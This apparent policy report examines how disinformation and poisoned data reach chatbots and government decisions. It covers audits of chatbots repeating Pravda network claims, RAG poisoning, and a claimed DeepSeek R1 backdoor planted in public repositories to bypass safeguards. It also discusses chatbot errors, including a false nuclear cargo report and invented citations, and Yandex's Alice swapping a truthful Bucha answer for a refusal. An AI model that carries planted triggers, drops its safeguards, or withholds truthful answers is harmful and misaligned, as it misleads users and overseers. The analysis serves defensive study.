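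The French broadcaster France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot correctly identified the story as false in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. An allied government whose officials work in a smaller language should therefore not rely on a chatbot audit conducted in English.

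The German broadcaster NDR analysed the German edition of Pravda, which had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, and then tested chatbots with 30 queries. The chatbots named the Pravda network as a source for only two of the queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

| Audit | What it tested | Answers | Result |
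|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 Pravda claims in three styles | 450 | 34 percent repeated the claim; 12 percent linked to the network |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts | 416 | 5 percent supported the claim; 8 percent referred to the network |
| Policy Genome, January 2026 | 6 chatbots, 7 narratives in three languages | 126 | DeepSeek supported propaganda in 29 percent of its Russian answers |
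| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models, claims of one sanctioned body | 3,000 | About 17 percent supported or amplified the claims |
| NDR, 2026 | Queries about the network's German stories | 30 | 2 named the network as a source |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 2 models, questions from data voids | 256 | About 70 percent repeated the claim; 20 and 34 percent presented it as true |

In every audit, the auditors chose questions they thought might produce Russian propaganda, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask such questions. These percentages therefore don't show how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

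### Retrieval or training

A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found it in a web search or learned it in training. An operator can quickly block a website from the chatbot's searches, but may have to retrain the model to remove something it has learned.

Most of the evidence in these audits points to retrieval. A link to a Pravda article usually means that the chatbot found it in a search. Dates can also indicate retrieval. The Global Disinformation Index asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. One of Mistral's answers was that Russia had control "as of August 2026". Claude's answer traced the claim to Russian state media on 19 July and noted that it had found no independent confirmation. A claim that recent almost certainly came from a search.

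Web traffic is further evidence of retrieval. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian outlets in the last quarter of 2025, according to 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. Claude supplied nearly 10 percent of the referrals to News Pravda, but the site's audience is small. In a related tactic that Demos calls RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning, propagandists place false material on credible-looking websites so that chatbots will treat it as reliable.

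None of this rules out an effect through training. A false answer without a link does not prove such an effect, because the Global Disinformation Index found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources. Auditors could separate the effects of training from those of web search by asking the same questions with search switched off. Any false claim that remained would have to come from the model itself or from rules its operator had added.

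Operators do add such rules. Policy Genome recorded a video of Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, giving a truthful answer about Russian responsibility for Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal, a switch that the training data cannot explain.

The Global Disinformation Index also compared Claude's answers in 34 cases with and without a list that excluded 191 websites from its searches. Sites on the list turned up in 30 cases without it and in only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 and 13. The claims may have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list. That would fit NewsGuard's warning that blocking Pravda leaves the original sources in place. Journalists also report that the Pravda network exploits Wikipedia. Claude may also have learned some of the claims in training. Thirty-four cases are too few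 to choose between these explanations.

The 250-document experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a different task from changing what they tell everyone about Ukraine. Centrum.cz nonetheless cites the result as evidence of how little text it takes to get information into a model.

### A declared campaign

The evidence about the Pravda network's purpose is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda network has spread Dougan's stories, but Viginum traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, not to him.

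A campaign for Israel is better documented. Clock Tower X, an American firm, registered with the US Department of Justice in September 2025 as an agent working for Israel. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires such firms to disclose their contracts and makes wilfully false statements in filings a crime. The firm agreed, under a $6 million contract, to produce websites and other content intended to shape the answers people get from GPT chatbots.

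The filing is strong evidence of intent because the firm itself declared the purpose, but it does not show that any chatbot's answers changed. The same pages could reach a chatbot through a search within days or enter a model's training data a year later, so the contract alone does not show which effect, if any, the money bought. The pages also need not contain anything false, and a check for accuracy would miss a large volume of true but one-sided text. Companies routinely write flattering pages for search engines to find, and it is hard to say where such publicity ends and data poisoning begins.

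### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a commercial model, in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. They say that the model's developer then used the text for training and that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Their only source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote.

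If R1 does drop its safeguards when a user types a phrase from those repositories, it may have learned the phrase in training, as Pliny claims. If the user's version of R1 could search the web, it may instead have found the repository and followed the text there. The phrase may also be an ordinary jailbreak that would work on a model never exposed to it.

DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model offline to rule out a web search as the explanation. To rule out an ordinary jailbreak, a tester would have to compare the phrase with similar ones that Pliny never posted, and preferably try it on a model whose training ended before he posted it. Even then, only DeepSeek could confirm that the repositories were in its training data. Without such tests, the episode is a plausible claim by an interested party, and Banerjee and Aarne are too confident in presenting it as proof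 that such attacks are already happening.

### Looking for attacks that nobody has reported

Domain prices measure exposure, the Clock Tower contract documents an attempt, and chatbot audits count outputs. None of them would reveal an attack that its maker kept secret. Carlini and colleagues looked for such an attack by searching for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures.

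Among the domains with more than ten pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, the team found one match by comparing how the pictures looked. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million pictures, about 45 percent of the list, had changed by August 2022. The team checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

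This makes a large attack by that method on those two datasets unlikely, at least up to 2022. But the team examined only about one in a thousand of the 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed picture, and an attack needs only 1,000 pictures. Chatbot audits are even less likely to expose a backdoor, because the auditors ask about falsehoods they already know and are unlikely to type a secret trigger by chance.

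## Audits and case reports from inside government

Governments' own mistakes can also reveal corrupted data. In the cases that became public in 2025 and 2026, officials relied on a chatbot's wrong conclusion, studies that did not exist, and an outdated record of a site that had a school on it. Nobody has reported that an adversary caused any of these failures, but probably no one would have noticed if one had.

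### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on CNN's website on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI.

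The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst put this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence (mainly intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

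Commanders treated the report as accurate. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that military aircraft had already taken off and that, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials did not look more closely at the underlying intelligence until that point, when they discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

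### Where the provenance was lost

The intelligence about the manifest had a known origin when the analyst received it. The intercepts presumably did too, since agencies record how they collect such material. The chatbot merged this material into a single conclusion. To check it, a reader would have needed to know which documents the chatbot had used and which of them mentioned nuclear components, though there may have been none that did. Citing a source for each statement would have exposed any missing support, but none of the accounts mentions that the chatbot cited sources.

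Using AI a second time made the problem worse by hiding it. Ynet points out that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable. They expect such a document to reflect an analyst's own assessment of the sources, but this one had probably been checked much less than it appeared. Officials learned only shortly before the boarding that AI had helped produce it, which suggests that the report didn't prominently disclose this.

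Officials found the error by going back to the original intelligence. They could have done so before any aircraft took off if the report had made clear which parts came from the intelligence and which from the chatbot.

Hashes and signatures would not have helped here, because the false statement first appeared in the chatbot's answer. An agency that uses chatbots this way needs lineage records for the answers as well as the inputs. These would include the question, the documents the chatbot used, the model version and the name of whoever checked the answer.

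The accounts differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot brought the classified and public information together. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the chatbot both. Ynet and Schuler write that the chatbot combined them. If the analyst supplied everything, the analyst could have compared the answer with the inputs. If the chatbot fetched the intercepts from a government database, the analyst may never have seen them, and the system's designers would share more of the blame.

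### How strong the evidence is

The account comes only from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Many other outlets have repeated it without independently confirming it. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

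CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between the two kinds of chatbot may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding.

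The story has changed in the retelling. TechRadar wrote in a headline that the ship supposedly had "nuclear arms on board", but the false report mentioned only components. Outlets also disagree on whether one source or two called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The four sources' outline of events is specific enough to be believable. The remark about a war is more speculative, because it depends on how China would have responded to a boarding.

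One of the sources told CNN that chatbots had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials also said there was no single standard for verifying these tools' output, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Some officials felt pressure to produce intelligence faster.

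More checking by people may not solve this. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If analysts behave the same way, requiring a person to approve each report will catch fewer errors than expected. In the ship case, officials caught the error by going back to the underlying intelligence.

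The Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its chatbot service, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. With so much use, a few publicly known errors could mean either that the tool is nearly always right or that its mistakes usually go unnoticed.

### References to studies that do not exist

Anyone can look up the references in a public report, so false ones are easier to find. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes official documents from three governments or agencies that contained false references.

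Outside researchers found incorrect references, some of them invented by AI, in threat reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published in 2025. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect, or about 5 percent. ENISA later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links.

South Africa's draft national AI policy had 67 academic citations. Journalists found that at least six of them, or 9 percent, were fabricated, and the government withdrew the draft. This percentage is not directly comparable to the ENISA figure, which also counts ordinary mistakes.

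The US government's health assessment, Make Our Children Healthy Again, cited studies that did not exist and attributed others to the wrong authors. The Washington Post found "oaicite", a marker left by OpenAI's software, in dozens of its footnotes. The marker shows that someone used the software to produce the footnote, but the cited study may still be real.

A footnote records a claim's provenance. A false footnote can be worse than none, because readers who would know to check an unsupported claim may assume that somebody has already checked one that cites a plausible journal article.

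In a 2023 study that George cites, GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. In a 2025 study, GPT-4o invented about one in five. All three models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The 2025 study also found that invented references were more common on specialised subjects. This would be a particular problem for governments, because few readers of a technical report know the literature well enough to notice them.

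George recommends that governments check every reference before publication, the way they audit budgets, and notes that software can do much of the checking. This would probably have caught most of the errors in all three documents. It would not catch a real article with false contents. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, largely because of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. An official who cited one of those papers before its retraction would have given a correct reference to false evidence, as the ally's navy in the ship project put a valid signature on doctored photographs.

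Paper mills corrupt the record deliberately, but they do it for money, and there is no sign that they were trying to mislead a government. The most likely explanation for the three official documents is that somebody used a chatbot and did not check its references.

Outsiders could find these errors because the documents were public, but readers of a classified report cannot ask outsiders to check it. An appeals court vacated a US court order that relied on nonexistent cases, but George argues that an intelligence assessment has no similar safeguard if commanders act on it at once. In the ship case, officials checked the intelligence in time, though only after the aircraft had taken off.

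### Old data and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US attack hit an elementary school in session in the southern city of Minab. It killed at least 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Drop Site News reporting described in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The United States at first denied striking the area. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the US responsible.

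The inquiry's early findings pointed to outdated data. According to Air Force Times, CNN's sources said Central Command had created the targeting coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school. The Azerbaijani news agency Report says CNN also reported that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

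If these accounts are right, somebody in the military knew that the record was wrong, but the strike went ahead anyway. A hash would not have revealed the error, because the record could become false without anyone altering it. A check on the record's age might have worked better. Each target could carry the date when somebody last confirmed what was there, and the software could refuse any target whose date was too old.

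AI's role in the strike is disputed. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In March, Albergotti (2026) had reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Both explanations can be true, because software that uses outdated records will produce outdated targets, and people decide whether to trust its output.

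The pace of the campaign made checking harder. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking a target took one hour, checking 1,000 in a day would take about 42 people working without a break. Planners had presumably checked many of the targets beforehand, so there may have been less to do that day. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. He also said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

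The Pentagon has not published its official findings. It opened a full investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times reports that senior officials plan to withhold the results until after the US elections in November 2026, although the Pentagon says the work is continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion.

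Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to examine both the Minab strike and the ship case. They also want the inspectors to have access to any similar cases the government has not disclosed. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

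### Whether the auditors can look

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside US agencies. Their staff audit records and investigate complaints. They can see classified material that journalists cannot, so they are well placed to find out whether someone corrupted an agency's data. Several Democratic members of Congress argue that these offices have become too weak to do their work.

In an August 2025 letter, Garcia (2025) quotes one inspector general's office that had fallen to its "lowest known staffing level based on historical data". Experienced auditors were the largest group to leave its biggest division, and the office described the leadership of its technology services as "decimated". An office auditing training data would probably need these two groups most. In November 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected to an overhaul of the Pentagon inspector general's office and pointed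 out that many audits begin with information from whistleblowers.

ProPublica reports that lawmakers have also asked the Pentagon why it did not cooperate with an inspector general's inquiry into its programme for preventing civilian harm. Crow and Warren write that the Army had stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm. Without such records, it is harder to tell whether the same database fault caused several strikes to go wrong. Current and former staff of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

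These letters all come from the administration's political opponents, who have reason to stress the damage. The staffing complaint carries more weight than the rest because it comes from an inspector general's office.

### Counting errors and attacks

The table lists the fault in each case and how it came to light.

| Case | Main fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | A false conclusion with no traceable source | Officials checked the underlying intelligence, and sources later told CNN |
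| ENISA threat reports | Incorrect references | Outside researchers checked the footnotes |
| South African draft AI policy | Invented references | Journalists checked the citations |
| US health assessment | Invented and misattributed studies | Outsiders checked the references |
| Minab strike | Outdated data, according to people briefed on the inquiry | Leaks from an unpublished investigation |

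Four of the five cases involve false or missing provenance, and the fifth, the Minab strike, involves stale data. None involves a reported attack on the data. This fits the common-sense view that error is far more frequent than sabotage, but five cases are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample and investigators could recognise every attack, attacks might still make up as much as 45 percent of such failures, because a sample of five would then contain no attacks about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

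The five cases are also far from a random sample. Each became public because somebody leaked it or because outsiders could check a published document. None came from an audit sample or a survey of officials, so they cannot show how common any fault is. Auditors would have to estimate that by drawing records at random from the databases that agencies use for AI and comparing them with an independent source. A survey could show how often officials think poor data hinders their work, but they would probably report the errors they had noticed and miss a well-hidden attack.

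Attacks are harder to recognise than errors because the results can look the same. If an adversary had slipped a false cargo record into a public shipping database, the chatbot might have reached the same conclusion about the Chinese ship. Investigators who already know that chatbots make things up have little reason to look further. If they recognised only one attack in five, they would have a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of finding none in five cases, even if all five were attacks. Mistakes that agencies introduce when they merge records can also hide an attack.

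Governments also have reasons to keep attacks secret. Announcing an attack would confirm to the adversary that it had worked and might reveal how investigators discovered it. Wartime attacks on data are especially likely to stay classified.

Adversaries are interested in the kind of public data the chatbot used. Schuler reports that Anthropic had disrupted an Iran-linked user who used its Claude models to track US naval forces from public information. The user collected data and is not reported to have altered any, but knowing which public sources reveal a ship's position would also help someone choose which ones to falsify.

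Ordinary errors go uncounted too. The false report about the Chinese ship stayed out of the news for months, and a similar error might never have become public if no aircraft had taken off in response. The true ratio of errors to attacks could therefore be higher or lower than these cases suggest.

In each of the five cases, an ordinary mistake is still the most likely explanation. To test that for the Chinese ship, investigators would need the exact public documents the chatbot used and a record of who changed them. Web pages and shipping databases change often, so that evidence may no longer exist unless the chatbot's operator kept copies.

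## Exchanging data between agencies

A record can be good enough for the agency that collected it and still mislead an agency that borrows it. One example is the US government's Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), which began about 40 years ago as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, according to WVIA's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to run their entire voter lists through it. SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens by the government's count in September 2026, but some of those flagged were citizens.

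### A field that changed its meaning

The errors that voters described in court come from the citizenship code that Social Security holds for each person, in which A stands for a US citizen and B for an immigrant with permission to work. The code may only reflect a person's status when she last dealt with the agency, though an election official would naturally read it as her current status. An immigrant who gets a Social Security card and later becomes a citizen need not report the change until she asks for a replacement card or claims a benefit.

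The citizenship field was probably accurate enough for its original purpose, because people update it when they claim benefits. SAVE checks it before many of them have had a reason to update it. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites warnings in internal documents from 2025 that inaccurate Social Security data could cause false results. Four naturalised citizens in Texas swore that the state had told them to prove their citizenship, and two of them lost their voter registrations.

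The correct answer often existed elsewhere in government. Homeland Security handles applications for citizenship, but SAVE searches the department's immigration records only if it has the person's immigration number. State election offices seldom have these numbers. If Social Security doesn't have the number either, the automated search stops and the state has to ask the voter for proof of citizenship. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026).

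Asking voters directly is a weak safeguard because many do not reply. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that Utah wrote to more than 5,000 voters whose citizenship it could not verify, and fewer than 2,000 responded. Many were older people who had not needed documents when they registered. In October the state sent ballots for federal races only to over 4,000 of those who had not replied.

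### Small error rates in large files

Agencies can also attach a record to the wrong person. Suppose a benefits office links 10 million claimants to a tax office's wage records, and 0.5 percent of the links (50,000) join two different people. Suppose also that 0.2 percent of the correctly linked claimants (19,900) have wages they did not declare, and that 40 percent of the wrong links (20,000) give a claimant a stranger's wages. A system that flags undeclared wages would produce 39,900 flags, and slightly more than half would be false. Although 99.5 percent of the links are correct, the wrong ones are concentrated among the people the office acts against.

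If the office then trained a model on those flags as examples of fraud, half of the examples would be honest people. Wrong links do much less harm when a model learns a common pattern. If a share λ of the links is wrong at random, the wrongly joined figures are unrelated on average, so the measured covariance between the two agencies' figures falls from C to (1 − λ)C, a drop of 0.5 percent when λ is 0.005.

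Wrong links are rarely random, though. If half of the 50,000 were among the links for 200,000 people who share a few common names, one in eight of that group's links would be wrong, and a model might learn to treat the group as suspicious. Asian Law Caucus (2026) raises a related concern in a Supreme Court brief, arguing that inaccurate name matching could exclude voters whose names do not follow common conventions.

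Errors were similarly concentrated in Texas. SAVE flagged 2,724 of the state's 18 million voters, and officials later found that about 20 percent of those flagged were citizens. These roughly 545 people make up 0.003 percent of the voter list. The number could be higher, because counties removed anyone who missed the 30-day deadline, and some citizens may never have responded. Texas referred 117 people for investigation, leaving about 2,060 who were neither found to be citizens nor referred. The groups suing over SAVE told the Supreme Court that the government had not released the system's error rate.

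Agencies are less likely to link records to the wrong person when they match on more identifying details. Suppose 1,000 people share a name and their birthdays are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. They form 499,500 pairs, so about 23 pairs would also share a date of birth. Adding the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have 10,000 possible values, cuts the expected number of pairs that match on all three to 0.002. SAVE can match on all three. This may be why the Texas statements concern outdated records about the right person rather than mistaken identity.

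Strict matching can miss true matches because of a typing error or a changed surname. In October 2026, UCLA researchers searched California's current voter file for 20,930 suspected noncitizen voters from a federal list and could not match 8,880 of them, or 42 percent, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). The researchers submitted this analysis in a lawsuit against the administration. Some of the unmatched people may have left the rolls and others may be registered under a different spelling, so 42 percent is not the share of mistaken identities. However, California could not have set aside these people's ballots, as the Justice Department demanded, without first working out who they were.

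### One request through X-Road

Estonia's agencies have exchanged data since 2001 through X-Road, software that lets one agency query another's database over the internet. There is no central store of records. For example, the pension agency could query the population register to find out whether a pensioner is alive and where she lives.

Both agencies must first register with X-Road. A certification authority issues a signing certificate to each agency and a separate certificate to its security server, the computer that connects the agency to X-Road. The security servers download a signed list of members and trusted authorities from a central server (O'Donoghue, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2019, *X-Road Security Architecture*).

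When an official enters the question, the pension agency's own software checks who she is. The agency's security server signs the request with the agency's key and sends it over an encrypted connection directly to the register's server. That server confirms that the pension agency is a member and that it may use this service. Membership alone gives no access to data. According to X-Road's *Security Server Architecture*, users must have signed "an appropriate agreement" with the provider. The register then looks up the pensioner, and its server signs the answer and sends it back. The central server never handles the question or the answer.

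Both security servers log the messages. By default, they obtain a trusted timestamp for all new messages once a minute, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* by NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops the software. If the timestamping service fails, the servers keep exchanging messages for up to four hours, but during that time the agencies have no independent proof of when each message existed.

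The register keeps its database and sends the pension agency only one answer, which is as current as the register's latest entry. If the answer later proves wrong, the agencies can use the log to check whether the register sent a false address or the pension agency recorded it incorrectly.

Hundreds of Estonian organisations use X-Road, and Finland runs its own national exchange on the same software. The two countries linked their systems in 2018. Each country's central server stores a file that identifies the other country's exchange as trusted. Security servers use this file to download the details they need to contact the other country's members. An Estonian agency can then query a Finnish one directly if the Finnish agency has given it access. Either country can end the arrangement by deleting the file. While the systems are linked, each country depends on the other to vet its own members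 properly.

### What X-Road leaves to its members

X-Road's signature covers the whole message, so a log works as evidence only if it contains the message's contents. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* describes a setting that keeps only the headers, and NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* warns that such a log is useful only for reporting and statistics. An agency may still prefer a headers-only log, because a full log is another copy of people's personal data, which X-Road stores unencrypted by default.

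X-Road also leaves differences in definition unresolved. It does not convert data between agencies' formats, and converting formats would not reconcile definitions. If the register's "address" means the pensioner's legal residence but the pension agency needs her mailing address, the agency may send her letters to the wrong house even though the register's answer was correctly signed.

X-Road also does not check individual officials. It identifies the organisation, and the register has to trust the pension agency to control its own staff. Estonia's Enforcement Register, which lets authorities query people's bank accounts, illustrates the risk. In July 2025 the Chancellor of Justice found that agencies had made such queries without a proper legal basis. ERR News' *Ministry cuts police and ISS access to bank data register over tracker* does not name the software that carried the queries, but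 signatures would not have prevented the misuse, because these were real agencies using access they had been given.

As a remedy, Parliament required a tracker that shows people who has looked at their bank data. The Justice Ministry suspended access for the police and the Internal Security Service, which missed the deadline of 1 October 2026. The tax authority met the deadline and kept its access. The tracker could also help with accuracy, since people are often the most likely to notice mistakes in their own data.

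Reliability also depends on outside services. Estonia's digital signature services failed for more than an hour on 1 January 2026, when software stopped accepting the certificates used to confirm whether a signer's certificate is still valid. *Estonian digital signature services restored after brief outage* (ERR News, 2026) does not report an X-Road failure. X-Road also relies on such confirmations, but its servers store copies, which should let them keep working during a short outage.

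### The US push to combine records

In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) set out to remove barriers between agencies' databases, with the stated aims of reducing duplication and detecting overpayments and fraud. According to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos to Stop Waste* (2025), the order covers both sharing and consolidating unclassified records, and directs agency heads to secure access to data from every state programme that receives federal money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), introduced in December, would write the order into law.

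Supporters have a good argument about fraud. If someone claims the same benefit in two states, neither state can detect it from its own records. *Ending data silos* (2025), a Nextgov opinion piece, calls keeping records separate a long-standing obstacle to accountability. Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio make a similar case for SAVE. They must keep accurate voter lists, and they argued in court that federal inaction had frustrated their efforts to check voters' eligibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *A federal tool to catch unauthorized immigrants*.

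Using such checks, Louisiana identified 390 alleged noncitizens among its 2.9 million registered voters, and 79 of the 390 had voted at least once over several decades. According to Biometric Update's *Rapid expansion of DHS’s citizenship database raises new election concerns*, Louisiana's secretary of state conceded that errors or bad information could explain some of the flags.

The watchdog group POGO argues that the order goes against good data security practice and helps the government deport people at the expense of privacy. Similar concerns arose in the 1960s, when proposals for a federal data centre that would combine agencies' files caused a public outcry. Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally requires an agency that shares a record without the person's consent to do so for a purpose compatible with the one for which it was collected.

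Pooling lets one team standardise definitions, remove duplicates and search for patterns across all the records. However, a single break-in exposes them all, and a single altered copy misleads every agency that uses it. Under an arrangement like X-Road, an attacker who alters the population register still misleads everyone who queries it, but does not gain access to tax records. X-Road's central server is still a shared weak point, because someone who controlled its signing key could probably add a false member to the list.

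SAVE falls between the two designs. Social Security keeps its master file and SAVE sends queries to it, but states also upload voter lists, which Homeland Security may share with its law enforcement, immigration and intelligence branches. If a state supplies only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number, Homeland Security receives the full number for every match. Leaving data with its owner also does not help if the owner's record is wrong, as with the outdated citizenship codes, which came from the agency that owned them.

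An agency can check details for another without handing over its records. For a programme that checks whether people may work, a 1996 US law limits the Social Security Administration to confirming or not confirming the details in an inquiry, and forbids using the data for anything else. This reduces the data that can leak or that other agencies can reuse, but an outdated record would still give a wrong answer.

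In June 2026 Judge Sooknanan ruled that the expanded SAVE violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on agency procedure. She did not decide the plaintiffs' claims about the accuracy of the records. On 25 September the Supreme Court let the system resume while the case continues. As WVIA reports, the majority accepted the government's argument that a 1996 immigration law permits the disclosures, and three justices dissented. Neither decision sets a standard for how accurate linked records must be.

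### Getting a correction to a trained model

Suppose the naturalised citizen gets Social Security to correct her record. Whether the correction helps her at other agencies depends on how they obtained the old record.

| How the agency gets the data | Its next decision | A model it has already trained |
|---|---|---|
| It queries the owner each time, as with X-Road | Uses the corrected record | Unchanged until someone retrains it |
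| It uses a pooled store | Uses the corrected record after the next update | Unchanged until someone retrains it |
| It made a copy once | Uses the old record | Unchanged, and the owner may not know that the copy exists |

None of these arrangements automatically corrects a model trained on a record that its owner later corrects. The owner would have to find out who received the old record, and each recipient would have to trace it to a dataset and then to a model. X-Road's logs can help identify the recipients if both agencies kept full logs, but tracing the record further depends on each recipient's own lineage records. A pooled store could make tracing easier, but only if its operator records every extract and agencies don't copy the extracts further.

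Facts that change often, such as citizenship or address, are better looked up with the agency responsible for them when a decision is made than learned in training. A fraud model could learn general patterns from old records and still look up the current address before anyone acts on its result.

Retraining takes less computation if the agency has split its data among 1,000 models that vote on each answer, as in Levine and Feizi's defence against poisoning, because withdrawing one person's record then means retraining only one model. A large correction would remove this advantage. The 50,000 wrong links in the benefits example would put about 50 bad records in each model's share of the data, so the office would have to retrain all 1,000 models.

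Withdrawing data is harder than correcting it, because cutting off access stops future queries but does not remove answers already provided. After the June ruling, Homeland Security disabled bulk uploads and searches by Social Security number. Florida's attorney general asked another court to restore them, because a December 2025 settlement required the department to provide them. Even if the searches had stayed off, registrations that states had already cancelled would have remained cancelled, and any model a state had trained on the flags would not have changed.

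## Sending data between allies with labels and gateways

Estonia's pension agency can query the population register directly because the two work under the same laws and on connected systems. A navy that wants to give an ally a secret picture of a ship works under different laws from the ally and on a separate secret network. Its government decides which countries may receive the picture, and the navy may refuse to reveal how it got it. Allied governments have detailed standards for who may see such a picture, but much less guidance to help the recipient decide whether to believe it.

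### Separate networks and different rules

In July 2025 the US military was still sharing classified data with allies through many separate bilateral networks, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025). An officer sharing one picture with three allies may have to copy it onto three networks, and any later correction has to reach all three copies. NATO's 32 members would need 496 networks (32 × 31 / 2) if every pair kept its own.

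Allies also use different classification levels. The United States has a Confidential level below Secret, but Britain abolished its own in 2014 and now uses only Official, Secret and Top Secret. A British system that receives a US Confidential picture has to treat it either as Secret, so fewer analysts can check it, or as Official, so more people can see it than the Americans intended.

Much of the data is also hard to reach. Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, argued that the alliance has enough sensors to track many air threats but cannot make use of them because the data sits in incompatible systems (Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025)). In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examined how the US military resupplies artillery and plans air sorties, and found that individual units held much of the necessary data in slides or in spreadsheets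 they had designed themselves. Allies are unlikely to get data that other US units can't get.

### Labels that state who may see a picture

The allies' main approach is data-centric security, which attaches access rules to each piece of data instead of relying on the network to keep outsiders away. The rules are stored in a confidentiality label, which is machine-readable metadata specifying how sensitive the data is and who may receive it. This label is separate from the training label "frigate", which identifies what the picture shows.

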